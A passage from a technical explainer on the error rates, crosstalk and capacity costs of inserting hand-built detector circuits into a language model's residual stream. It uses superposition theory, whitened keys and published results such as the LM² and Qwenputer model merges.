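Changing the threshold can't lower both error rates at once. That requires a stronger signal or less noise. If the feature appears at strength 2 while the others stay at 1, a threshold of 1 gives false and missed rates of about 0.001% each. Widening the stream to about 2,300 dimensions would bring both rates down to 0.035% at a threshold of 0.5, but the engineer usually can't change the host's width.

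Rates per token can also look better than they are. At 0.035% per token, about half of all 2,000-token passages would contain at least one false firing, if firings were independent. (A unit with a quadratic gate has no sharp threshold, so weak readings leak through a little instead of being blocked.)

Normalisation changes the units of the calculation. Vompa notes that RMSNorm multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But that factor depends on how many features are active at the token. Fifty nearly perpendicular features of strength 1 make a vector of length about $\sqrt{50}$, and RMSNorm, leaving aside its learned scales, rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$. After normalisation, the noise on a random key has a standard deviation of about 1 however many features are active, and a single feature gives a reading of $\sqrt{d/k}$, or 4.2 for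 $k = 50$. The old threshold of 0.5 becomes 2.1. At a token with 100 active features, a detector with this fixed threshold still fires falsely 1.7% of the time, but the feature's reading falls to 3.0, so the miss rate rises to 19%. In a normalised host, tokens with many active features therefore tend to cause missed detections rather than false ones.

### Typical inputs and worst cases

These figures are averages over different sets of active features. If fifty active features each overlapped the key by 0.033 with the same sign, the false reading would be 1.67, well above the reading for the real feature. Such a combination rarely occurs in random text, but someone searching for one might find it.

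*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that reading every one of $m$ features accurately, for every combination of $k$ active ones, requires the number of dimensions to grow roughly as $k^2$. Vompa's guarantee, which covers a fixed set of active features in random directions, needs growth only in proportion to $k \log m$. Garg and colleagues also show that giving each reader a bias and an activation function hardly changes the worst-case requirement, so an ordinary threshold does not avoid it. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) accordingly treats a guarantee certified on random inputs as a statement about typical use. Such a guarantee may be enough for a detector that adds a convenience, but a detector that users have a reason to trigger or evade needs tests on inputs chosen to make it fail.

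### Write crosstalk

Now let the circuit write a vector of length $a$, and let some later unit read the stream along a random direction of length 1. By the argument used for the key, the unit's reading shifts by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt d} .$$

In 896 dimensions this is $0.033a$. A unit built to read the circuit's output receives the full $a$, about thirty times as much.

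Averaged over many later units, an output of length $a$ adds as much interference as $a^2$ extra active features would. Doubling the length to make sure the output has its intended effect therefore quadruples the added interference. For a host unit with a threshold of 0.5 and fifty features already active, an output of length 1 raises the false firing rate from 1.7% to 1.8%. An output of length 5, equivalent to 25 more features, raises it to 4.2%.

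Each shift is small, but the shifts do not average out over tokens. The circuit writes the same vector whenever it fires, so it pushes any given reader in the same direction each time. If it fired at every token, it would in effect have changed the bias of every later unit. With $M$ later readers and a circuit that fires at a fraction $q$ of tokens, the expected total of the squared shifts, per token, is

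$$q\,M\,\frac{a^2}{d} .$$

Firing rate affects this total as much as any other factor and is often the easiest to change. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts false firing 48-fold, which reduces the total on ordinary text as much as making the output seven times shorter. A shorter output would also weaken the intended effect, while a higher threshold causes missed detections.

Attention can also combine false firings from many positions. Suppose a later head averages the output direction over a long text. At a threshold of 0.5, false firings contribute $0.017a$ to the average, while true firings, at one token in a thousand, contribute only $0.001a$. A detector for whether a condition held anywhere in the document would then respond mostly to false firings.

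An average over readers can also hide errors. If each of 10,000 readers errs on 0.035% of tokens, the average error rate is negligible, yet at least one reader errs on about 97% of tokens, assuming the errors are independent. *The Ball and the Box* gives an extreme example, in which a layer has an expected error fraction below $10^{-21}$ and still fails on most inputs. Whether a single wrong reader matters depends on what it controls, so it helps to look at the largest individual shifts as well as the total.

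### Why real features are worse near the target

The assumption of random directions is reasonable on average, because no arrangement of the host's features can keep them all far apart. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a standard lower bound on the largest overlap among a set of unit vectors. For 100,000 features in 896 dimensions, the bound is 0.0333, almost exactly the size of a typical random overlap. The paper's toy model, in which squared overlaps shrink in proportion to $1/d$, also agreed quantitatively with four families of open language models. This supports the estimate for an average pair of features but is little evidence about a particular key.

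Unequal strengths are easy to include. In Vompa's derivation, the variance for features of strengths $x_j$ is

$$\frac1d \sum_j x_j^2 ,$$

so fifty features of strength 1 and one of strength 5 count as 75. But when a few strong features dominate the sum, the normal curve no longer describes it well. A feature that is always present at strength 20, with a typical overlap of 0.033, adds or subtracts 0.67 at every token. The engineer can compensate for a constant offset by moving the threshold. A strong feature that comes and goes is harder to deal with, because the right threshold then depends on whether it is present.

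The more serious problem is that related features lie close together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress passages of Wikipedia text, each represented by which of 10,000 common words it contained. At 200 dimensions, words grouped by meaning. The groups weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models. Overlap is useful to the autoencoder here because it lets the presence of one word help reconstruct another that often appears with it, such as "December" and "Christmas".

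The same arrangement makes an inserted detector fire falsely where this is most likely to cause confusion. Suppose a key for "Christmas" has an overlap of 0.3 with each of three features, for December, winter and gifts. On a passage about December shopping that never mentions Christmas, these features alone give a reading of 0.9. With the usual noise added, a detector with a threshold of 0.8 fires on about 66% of such tokens, compared with the 0.035% predicted for random directions. Skianis and Likas saw similar behavior in the keys they wrote for Qwen, which also responded to related tasks.

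Clustering also distorts the miss rate. In a typical Christmas passage, the related features raise the reading to 1.9, so the engineer might set the threshold at, say, 1.4. The detector would then miss most cases of what Vompa calls "Christmas in July", where the feature appears without the features that usually accompany it. Prieto and colleagues similarly point out that their autoencoder's interference no longer aligns with the signal on examples whose correlations differ from those in the training data.

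Their evidence comes from a small autoencoder, though they cite earlier findings of similar clusters in language models. In toy models with correlated features, Elhage and colleagues sometimes saw two features merge into one. If two features have merged at a layer of the host network, no key at that layer can separate them.

Features that never occur together pose a different risk, this time to the host. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two groups of a hundred features, where only one group could be active at a time. The weights between groups varied more than those within groups, and some were very large and negative. These weights did no harm on the training data because features from different groups were never active together. A circuit that writes a feature in a new context can make such a pair active at once, and a large weight between them would then affect the result.

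### Using measured activations instead

The engineer can account for these complications without identifying the host's features. To do this, the engineer runs the host on a large sample of ordinary text and saves the stream vectors $x$ at the point where the detector would read them, after any normalisation. Computing $w \cdot x$ for each vector gives the distribution of false readings, which reflects the host's real correlations and strengths. The false-firing rate is the fraction of these readings above a proposed threshold. The miss rate is the fraction of readings below the threshold on examples where the condition holds. Because no weights have changed, the engineer can compare hundreds of keys on the same saved vectors.

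The sample has to be large enough to contain failures. In the simulations, Vompa evaluated only settings with at least 100 failures, since the relative error of a count of $N$ rare events is about $1/\sqrt N$. Measuring a false-firing rate of 0.035% to within about 10% therefore takes roughly 286,000 tokens, and more in practice because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The engineer also needs a separate sample of near misses, such as December passages without Christmas, because these are so rare in a general sample that the detector could fail on nearly all of them without visibly changing the average.

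The mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the saved vectors summarise much of this information. For any key, the false readings have mean $w \cdot \mu$ and variance

$$w^\top \Sigma\, w .$$

The random-direction estimate is the special case in which $\Sigma$ is $k/d$ times the identity matrix. If the measured variance for a key is ten times $k/d$, that key overlaps with directions along which the host varies a lot.

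The engineer can check write crosstalk in a similar way. For each later unit with input vector $r$, the engineer computes $r \cdot v$, where $v$ is the vector the circuit would write, and divides it by the standard deviation of $r \cdot x$ at that unit's layer. A shift of 0.2 may be trivial for a unit whose reading normally varies by 3, but not for one whose reading varies by 0.1. If the host uses normalisation, $v$ needs the same scaling as the rest of the stream. This check covers only the direct effect on each unit, so the engineer has to run the host with $v$ added to find indirect effects through units that respond to $v$ and change their own output.

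### Choosing a key by whitening

Garg and colleagues show that the best key for a feature need not be the obvious choice, the direction $u$ along which the host represents it. In their smallest example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, so reading along the cat direction also picks up some of the happy feature. A cat key perpendicular to the happy direction reads the cat feature perfectly. Crosstalk depends on how much a feature's key overlaps with the other features' directions, so it can be low even when the features' own directions overlap heavily.

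With hundreds of unknown features, the engineer cannot choose a key perpendicular to each of them, but $\Sigma$ shows where their combined effect is greatest. Require the key to read exactly 1 for the target, $w \cdot u = 1$, and make the variance of its background readings as small as possible. Setting the derivative of $w^\top \Sigma\, w - 2\lambda\,(w \cdot u - 1)$ to zero gives $\Sigma w = \lambda u$, and the constraint fixes $\lambda$:

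$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1} u}{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}, \qquad \text{with background variance} \quad \frac{1}{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u} .$$

Whitening multiplies every stream vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which makes the background equally variable in all directions. The formula above is equivalent to using the obvious key in the whitened space. The resulting key's variance is never larger than that of $u$ itself, $u^\top \Sigma\, u$, and equals it only if $u$ is a principal axis of $\Sigma$.

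For example, suppose the background variance is 0.056 in every direction except one, $b$, where it is 4 because $b$ carries some common property of the text. Suppose also that $u$ has length 1 and an overlap of 0.3 with $b$. Using $u$ as the key gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.64. If the background is normally distributed, the detector then fires falsely about 22% of the time at a threshold of 0.5. The whitened key has an overlap of only 0.005 with $b$, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 and the false firing rate to about 2.2%, close to the 1.7% for fully random directions.

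The drawback is that the key must be longer. A key at an angle $\theta$ to $u$ needs length $1/\cos\theta$ for its dot product with $u$ to stay at 1, so this one is 5% longer than $u$, and a key 60 degrees away would be twice as long. A longer key amplifies whatever $\Sigma$ does not include, such as rounding error or features that were missing from the sample. Garg and colleagues prove a related limit. If keys and feature directions all have lengths close to 1, and every feature is read accurately, each key must nearly coincide with its feature's direction.

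Estimating $\Sigma$ also takes many tokens, because for an 896-dimensional stream it has about 402,000 distinct entries. With too few tokens, some directions will appear to have almost no variance by chance, and the inverse will weight the key heavily toward them. The usual remedy is to use $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$ instead, with a small constant $\lambda$ chosen by testing keys on text left out of the estimate. As $\lambda$ grows, the key's direction approaches that of $u$.

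The engineer also has to find $u$. A simple choice is the average stream vector when the condition holds minus the average when it does not. With that choice, whitening gives Fisher's linear discriminant. If all the positive examples are ordinary Christmas passages, $u$ will also have a large component that represents December. Including positive examples from unusual contexts reduces this problem.

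Whitening minimises variance, so it does little to suppress a rare feature, which contributes little variance even if it interferes strongly when it appears. Suppose now that $b$ is a related concept present at 0.1% of tokens with strength 3. The obvious key reads 0.9 on those tokens. Whitening on ordinary text reduces its overlap with $b$ only from 0.30 to 0.26, and the key still reads 0.78. If the engineer estimates $\Sigma$ from a sample in which half the tokens contain the concept, the overlap drops to 0.008 and the reading to about 0.02. The data used to choose the key should therefore include near-miss passages similar to those collected for testing, but not the same ones.

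A single key is limited to one weighted sum, but a circuit spread over several layers could estimate the strongest interfering features and subtract them before reading the weak one. Vompa tried this kind of step-by-step reading on activations from Qwen3-4B, taking one feature at a time, subtracting it and repeating the search 32 times. Replacing the model's activations with the resulting reconstruction raised its loss by 0.04, compared with 0.10 for reading all the features at once. Another method, which corrected all the estimates together 16 times, raised the loss by 0.13. Vompa attributes the difference to the few very large activations in language models, which the one-at-a-time method can remove first. These are methods for analysing a model, so the results show only that subtracting strong features helps when a reader has already learned the directions of many features.

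### Interference weights in trained models

The checks so far measure how far readings move, but not how much that movement affects the host's predictions. Researchers at Anthropic have studied how predictions are affected by interference weights, the useless connections that superposition produces in ordinary networks.

Olah and colleagues began with a toy model of the kind described earlier, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a virtual weight from every feature to every other. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so the weights between different features are interference. They proposed two definitions of interference that also apply when the ideal weights are less obvious. The first is based on comparing the actual weights with those the model would have if it had room to represent every feature separately. Under the second, a virtual weight counts as interference if removing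 it alone doesn't raise the loss.

When Olah and colleagues trained the model twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were large and positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds. They asked readers to treat all this with low confidence, like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

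Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) followed this up in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP layer with 4,096 more interpretable features plus an error term, and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. They then measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. They also measured its helpfulness, which is the average rise in loss when they remove it and is negative for harmful weights.

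Their clearest example of interference concerns the token "IN", as in the middle of the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the prediction increases the loss. But it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model override it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" and "E" at the top, both sensible continuations in capitals.

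Turner and colleagues derive a formula that shows how a large weight can do so little. If a weight adds $\delta$ to the score of a wrong token that ends up with probability $p$, removing the weight lowers the loss at that position by

$$-\ln\bigl(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-\delta})\bigr) .$$

For $\delta = 3$ and $p = 0.1$, the gain is 0.10 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). If the token's probability $p$ is only 0.0001 even with the weight in place, the gain is 0.0001 nats.

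Across the model, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The loss was 3.38 nats with all virtual weights in place. Removing the least effective 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. Interference therefore harms this model, but training kept the harm small relative to the benefit of the useful weights.

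### Applying these findings to a written unit

The size of a connection is a poor measure of the damage it does. Large dot products between a circuit's value and the host's later keys may be mostly harmless if those keys control things that are implausible whenever the circuit fires. A modest dot product with a unit that is often close to its threshold can matter more. It makes sense to weight each connection by how often both ends are active together when deciding which ones to examine.

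The finding that effective weights are mostly helpful does not carry over. It reflects selection, since training reduces harmful weights with large effects far more strongly than harmless ones. Nothing has selected the side effects of a new unit in this way. Their effectiveness can even serve as an estimate of their harm. Let a false firing change the score of each possible next token $j$ by $\Delta_j$. If the host gives the tokens probabilities $p_j$, and the true next token is $t$, the loss changes by

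$$\ln \sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta_j} \;-\; \Delta_t .$$

If the host's probabilities are well calibrated and the false firing contains no extra information about what comes next, the average of this expression over $t$ is never negative, so the false firing cannot help on average. For small score changes, this average is about $\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$, half the variance of the changes under the host's own probabilities. Turner and colleagues use the same expression to define effectiveness, but an effective weight in their trained model may help or hurt.

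If the vectors that produce the scores have length 1, an output of length 5 in a random direction of 896 dimensions raises the loss by at most about 0.014 nats each time it fires by accident. At a false-firing rate of 1.7%, that averages 0.00024 nats per token. This estimate leaves out the final normalisation and every indirect path through later layers, so it is only a starting point for a small output and does not replace running the host.

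The pruning result, that 70% of connections can be removed with little harm, suggests that the host doesn't depend on most of its connections, but new ones could still do harm. An engineer also can't delete only the bad connections of a new unit. Turner and colleagues point out that virtual weights are products of the model's matrices, so no edit to the real parameters removes just one. Changing a circuit's value to avoid one later key also changes its overlap with all the other keys.

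Finally, helpfulness depends on the data used to measure the loss. A circuit that makes the host answer with antonyms where it used to repeat the word may raise the loss on the original training text at the tokens where it works as intended. The engineer therefore has to measure the loss separately for inputs that do and don't meet the circuit's condition, and count a rise as crosstalk only where the circuit was supposed to do nothing. Small effects also take a lot of text to detect. Turner and colleagues averaged each sampled weight's effect over a billion tokens, because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. An unchanged score on a benchmark of a few hundred questions rules out large damage from an insertion, but not slight damage on every page of text.

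## How much capacity the circuit uses, and the cost of adding more

Whether a host network has room for a circuit depends on how much of the shared space the circuit takes up and how much this degrades the host's own features. A single detector usually takes up a small fraction of one dimension. Widening the network to give the circuit its own dimensions removes most of the interference but makes the whole model larger.

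### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature with direction $w_i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} .$$

The sum covers all features, including feature $i$ itself, so $C_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. Each of the three arrows at 120 degrees in the earlier example has capacity $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, and each of the five arrows in the pentagon has capacity $\tfrac25$. In both cases the total capacity is 2, the number of dimensions, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

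Now suppose an engineer adds a fourth arrow of length 1 to the plane with three.

| Position of the new arrow | New arrow | Arrow 1 | Arrow 2 | Arrow 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Along arrow 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.94 |
| At right angles to arrow 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.96 |

The new arrow gets a capacity of 0.40 at any angle, because its squared overlaps with three evenly spread arrows always add up to 1.5. The angle mainly affects how the loss of capacity is divided among the existing features. It also changes the total loss slightly, from 0.46 when the new arrow lies along arrow 1 to 0.44 when it is at right angles to it.

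The same calculation works for an 896-dimensional stream that holds 8,960 features in random directions. A new direction's squared overlap with each of them averages $1/896$, so the overlaps sum to 10 and the new feature has a capacity of $1/(1+10)$, or about 0.091. The existing features together lose 0.083, about nine-tenths of the new feature's capacity. On average each loses only 0.01% of its capacity, but a feature that overlaps with the new direction by 0.3 loses 0.8%.

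Making the circuit's output vector longer gives the circuit more capacity, but the host's features lose more capacity for each unit the circuit gains. A vector of length $a$ has a capacity of $a^2/(a^2+10)$. At length 5, this is 0.71 dimensions, and the host's features lose a total of 2.1 dimensions.

### What a capacity of 0.09 means

If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its reading along $w_i$, so a capacity of 0.091 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.30. A detector can still be useful at this correlation because it only has to distinguish present from absent, so capacity is better for comparing directions than for predicting error rates. For example, if 50 of the 8,960 features are active at a typical token, each is present at about 0.56% of tokens. Under the normal approximation used earlier, a detector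 with a threshold of 0.8 finds 80% of the true cases, and about 93% of its firings are correct.

The formula also requires a list of the host's features, which the engineer rarely has. An alternative definition from Scherlis and colleagues whitens the space first and then takes the squared length of the feature's direction. If the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and span the stream, this is

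$$\tilde C_i = w_i^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} w_i .$$

The standard regression formula confirms an earlier, unchecked suspicion that a feature's capacity equals the squared correlation between the feature and its readout when the network uses the best possible linear key. These capacities sum to exactly the number of dimensions, so existing features together lose as much capacity as a new one gains.

This version is easy to estimate from saved activations. Let $\Sigma$ be the background covariance, $u$ the direction of the new feature and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its value. If the feature is uncorrelated with the background, its share is

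$$\frac{\sigma^2\, u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}{1 + \sigma^2\, u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u} .$$

A condition that holds at one token in a thousand, with strength 1, has a variance of about 0.001. Against the background variance of 0.056 assumed earlier for Qwen2.5-0.5B, it uses about 0.018 of a dimension. This share is small because a rare feature accounts for little of the variation in the stream.

### Why a trained network has no unused capacity

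Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed budget of capacity among features. As long as extra capacity never raises the loss, the best solution uses the whole budget. The most valuable features each get a full dimension, and the least valuable get no capacity. The others share dimensions, with capacity divided so that a little more would lower the loss at the same rate, $\lambda$, for each feature.

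If a circuit takes a small amount of capacity $\delta$ from any of the features that share dimensions, the loss rises by about $\lambda\delta$. Taking it from a feature with its own dimension raises the loss by at least as much. This is a lower estimate for an inserted circuit, because it assumes that the remaining features can rearrange themselves optimally, which they can't do without further training.

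A toy model that has to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs with fewer squaring units than inputs can be solved exactly. Features share dimensions only if they are sparse enough, as in the toy models described earlier. When each input is present 1% of the time, features whose importance differs by a factor of up to about 90 can share dimensions.

The toy model also shows that the arrangement of features affects how far damage can spread. When a network uses all its capacity, its features fall into blocks at right angles to one another, and each feature interferes only with others in the same block. The squaring model forms one large block, while the autoencoders of Elhage, Hume and colleagues often form many small ones, such as pairs of opposite directions. In a host with small blocks, an engineer could confine the interference to a few features by placing a circuit's direction inside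 one block, but those features would lose much of their capacity, and the circuit might be hard to distinguish from them.

### How many small computations fit

Storing a feature takes much less room than computing one. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) reports that a network can represent $m'$ features with as few as about $\log m'$ neurons, but needs at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons and $m' \log m'$ parameters to compute them. These lower bounds apply to a broad class of problems that includes permutations and pairwise logical operations. They imply that $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. Because the bounds leave out constant factors, they show how this limit grows but not its value for a particular host. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 neurons raises the limit by a factor of about 3.7.

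The parameter bound is intuitive. Specifying one permutation of $m'$ items takes about $m' \log m'$ bits, so the weights need to store roughly that many bits to record which permutation the network computes.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct networks that compute many things at once. They assume that features are either 0 or 1, at most $s$ of the $m$ features are active together, and the network is an MLP with ReLU units. A linear readout must recover every answer to within an error $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input. Their main task is to compute the AND of every pair of features. One unit can compute a single AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so using a separate unit for each pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 units.

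Their construction instead connects each unit to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active. The average output of all the units connected to two particular features indicates whether both are present. With 40,000 units, each connected to any given input with probability 5%, a pair of features shares about 100 units. If only those two features are present, all the shared units output 1, so the average is 1. If one of the pair is present along with a third feature, about five of the 100 units are also connected to the third feature and fire, so the average is about 0.05 instead of 0. The 40,000 units can therefore replace 499,500, with errors that stay small as long as few features are active at once.

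Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and sparsity, the required width grows only as a power of $\log m$ when each input has its own dimension. When the inputs are in superposition, their theorem gives a width of $\sqrt m$ up to logarithmic factors, although their abstract gives the larger figure of $m^{2/3}$. This is consistent with the limit of $n^2/\log n$ because their width excludes the weights of the readers, and each AND that the network later uses needs its own reader.

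The logarithmic factors can be very large. The proof for inputs with their own dimensions uses a width proportional to $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$. With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and an error of 0.1, this width exceeds the number of feature pairs until there are about 400,000 features. The 40,000-unit example shows that savings can begin with far fewer features if the engineer accepts a small typical error without a guarantee for every pair and input. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so a deep circuit needs extra layers to correct them. Hänni and colleagues state that, with these extra layers, a network of width $d$ can emulate a circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$.

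None of this reduces the capacity a single detector needs. One AND takes one unit, and spreading it over a hundred units helps only if they also serve other pairs, as they might when many circuits share a network. Another of their theorems shows that a linear reader can recover all the pairwise ANDs from a wide enough MLP with random weights. A host may therefore already compute the combination the engineer wants to detect. The engineer can check this by fitting a linear classifier to the host's MLP activations before writing a new unit.

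The theorem covers random weights and inputs with their own dimensions, conditions that a trained host does not meet. Researchers still disagree about which trained networks compute in superposition, and *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues against one proposed example.

### Spare units and spare directions

A circuit needs units to compute with and directions in the residual stream to carry its signals. Units are far more plentiful. A host network with 24 layers and four MLP units per residual stream dimension in each layer has 96 units per dimension in total. Each unit also belongs to a single layer, while all layers read from and write to the same stream.

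To find near-silent units, the engineer runs the host on a large sample of text and records how strongly each unit fires. If unit $i$ has activation $g_i$ and value $v_i$, the typical size of its contribution is

$$\lVert v_i \rVert \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]} .$$

For a gated unit, $g_i$ is the product of the two input responses, so a unit with a large response from $W_{\text{gate}}$ can still output almost nothing if the response from $W_{\text{up}}$ is near zero. The unit's share is its squared contribution divided by the layer's mean squared output. The shares of uncorrelated units add, so removing 100 of them with a share of 0.01% each changes the layer's output by about 1% in mean square. The engineer should therefore set all the chosen units to zero together and measure the loss, because testing each one separately can miss the combined effect.

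A unit with a low average contribution may still be in use, because the host's own detectors for rare conditions are inactive most of the time. A unit that fires at one token in a million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of a million tokens, and a sample of about three million reduces that chance to 5%. The sample should include code, other languages and whatever specialised text the host has to handle. Each unit's largest contribution is worth recording alongside its average.

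Spare directions are harder to count. The stream has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so in theory storing a feature takes up little capacity. But when the host is using the whole stream, nearly all of those directions carry some of its activity, and the engineer needs one that carries very little. If the squared overlaps with the host's features sum to 0.5 along some direction instead of 10, a circuit there gets two-thirds of a dimension, about seven times as much as in a random direction.

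For a candidate direction $u$ of length 1, the engineer can measure three things:

- how much the host writes there, which is the variance $u^\top \Sigma\, u$ at each layer between the circuit's output and the point where something reads it
- how strongly the host reads it, which is the sum of $(r \cdot u)^2$ over the input vectors $r$ of all later layers, including attention and the final output matrix
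- how much the loss rises when the component along $u$ stays fixed at its average value

A circuit gets little interference from the host if the host's activations have low variance along the circuit's direction, and it disturbs the host little if later layers respond weakly to that direction. A direction can meet one condition without the other. For example, a rarely used signal has low variance, but later layers may respond to it strongly. The third measurement tests how much worse the host performs without the direction, and it has to cover rare inputs for the same reason as the test of silent units.

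A single figure for the number of dimensions in use can be misleading. One common measure is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of their squares. This measure gives 3.6 for an 896-dimensional stream with a variance of 1,000 along one axis and 1 along each of the others, although the host uses all 896 dimensions. Language models have a few very large activations, so a low value is weak evidence of unused dimensions.

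### Adding width and layers

The engineer can avoid searching for spare directions by enlarging the network. Divyansh Agrawal did this in Qwenputer, which compiles a 32-bit processor into extra layers of the language model Qwen3.5-4B. His QwenPU adds a vector unit to that processor. Willison (2026) describes a project inspired by Qwenputer, in which Drew Breunig used the AI model Opus 5.5 to build the processor of a Nintendo games console into Qwen3.5-4B.

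Chawla and Dhiman's LM² system extends Agrawal's compiler. It inserts their story generator into Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. Merging widens the stream to 5,632 dimensions and adds 40 layers before the original 24. Four measures keep the circuit and the host model separate.

First, the merge pads the host's matrices with zeros to fit the wider stream, so the original layers neither read from nor write to the new dimensions. Second, it shrinks the host's normalisation weights by a factor of 2.35. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square over all dimensions, and adding 4,608 zeros lowers that value, so without the correction the normalised values would be 2.35 times too large. Omitting it seriously damaged the host in Sah's tests on Qwen 3.5 4B.

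Third, every part of the circuit outputs exactly zero on ordinary text. The circuit responds only to 8,192 new tokens, each of which stands for one character of a story and a position. The zero output keeps the normalisation correct on text, because the added dimensions contribute nothing to the length of the stream vector. The design also lowers the scores of the new tokens by about a million at text positions, so the host never produces one by accident.

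Fourth, on story tokens the circuit sets a flag that mutes the host's original layers. These layers then add nothing to the stream, and the ones that carry memory from token to token leave it unchanged.

| | 0.8B host | 4B host |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (compiled + original) | 40 + 24 | 16 + 32 |
| Stream dimensions before and after | 1,024 → 5,632 | 2,560 → 11,776 |
| Size of merged model | 18.1 GB | about 56 GB |
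| Mean KL divergence from the original host | 0.000665 | 0.000690 |
| Identical continuations | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

At two bytes per parameter, the original 0.8B host is about 1.6 GB, so the merged model is roughly eleven times as large. Padding alone would bring the host to about 8.8 GB, most of it zeros. The increase is this large mainly because the circuit is large. Each private dimension adds about 1.6 MB to the 0.8B host, so a detector with 64 of them would add about 0.1 GB. A private dimension has a capacity of 1 and uses none of the capacity available to the host's features.

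LM² also shows how to save stream dimensions by making better use of MLP units. The original compiler gave each of the story generator's neurons its own dimension to hold its output until the next layer read it. Chawla and Dhiman instead multiply each output by its outgoing weights immediately and add the results to the sums that the next layer needs, which keeps 6,400 values out of the stream. This change, together with building some memory lookups only when the circuit needs them, cut the width from 6,912 to 5,632 and the model from 22 GB to 18.1 GB. A detector that combines twenty pieces of evidence can save dimensions in the same way if all twenty units write to one direction.

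A circuit can also save space by spreading its computation over more tokens. QwenPU runs its story generator as a program, one instruction after another, and needs about 25,000 host tokens to produce one character, where LM² needs one. But it is smaller, at 26.7 GB against about 56 GB for LM² in the same 4B host. Its generator, a different network, also predicts stories better, at 0.894 bits per character against 1.145 for the LM² generator in the 0.8B host (lower is better). A detector that has to respond at every token cannot save space this way, because it must reach its answer in a single pass through the layers.

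### Why the host still changes slightly

The KL divergence here is the average extra loss from using the merged model's next-token probabilities when the original host's are correct. By the approximation in the previous section, a divergence of 0.000665 corresponds to changes of about 0.04 in the token scores, assuming the figures are in nats. Changes this small visibly affect the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. The merged model then picks the other token, and the rest of the continuation can differ.

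The continuations were 32 tokens long. If such switches were independent, 15 matches out of 16 would correspond to a switch at about 0.2% of tokens, and 11 out of 16 to a switch at about 1.2%. With so few prompts, the difference between the two hosts could easily be due to chance, and their KL divergences are almost the same.

In exact arithmetic the divergence would be zero. Chawla and Dhiman state that the host's computation is unchanged up to bfloat16 rounding, but they did not test whether rounding accounts for the whole divergence. Rounding is a plausible explanation because multiplying the normalisation weights by 0.426 and storing them in bfloat16 again can change each weight by up to 0.4%. Larger matrices can also make the hardware add the same numbers in a different order, which changes how the sums round.

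An engineer could test this by comparing the original and merged hosts in 32-bit arithmetic. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small errors, so it should almost disappear if rounding is the cause. Any divergence that remains must come from a mistake in the merge or a connection between the circuit and the host.

One such connection exists, but these prompts could not reveal it, because the original host has no story tokens and any comparison with it has to use ordinary text. When a conversation does contain a story, the muted attention layers still store keys at the story positions, and later text can attend to them. Suppose a relevant earlier word has an attention score of 5 and each of 300 story characters has a score of 0. The softmax divides a fixed total among all positions, so the weight on the word falls from nearly 1 to 0.33 even if the characters contribute nothing.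 In a recorded demonstration, the host named the capital of France correctly after two stories of this length, but one easy question is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

### What an isolated circuit cannot read

LM²'s circuit is guaranteed to output zero on ordinary text because it responds only to special tokens. A detector for a condition in ordinary text has to respond to that text, so it can't have the same guarantee. Placing the compiled layers before the host's, as LM² does, is also a problem for such a detector, because the stream there encodes which token is present but does not yet contain the host's representation of what the text means.

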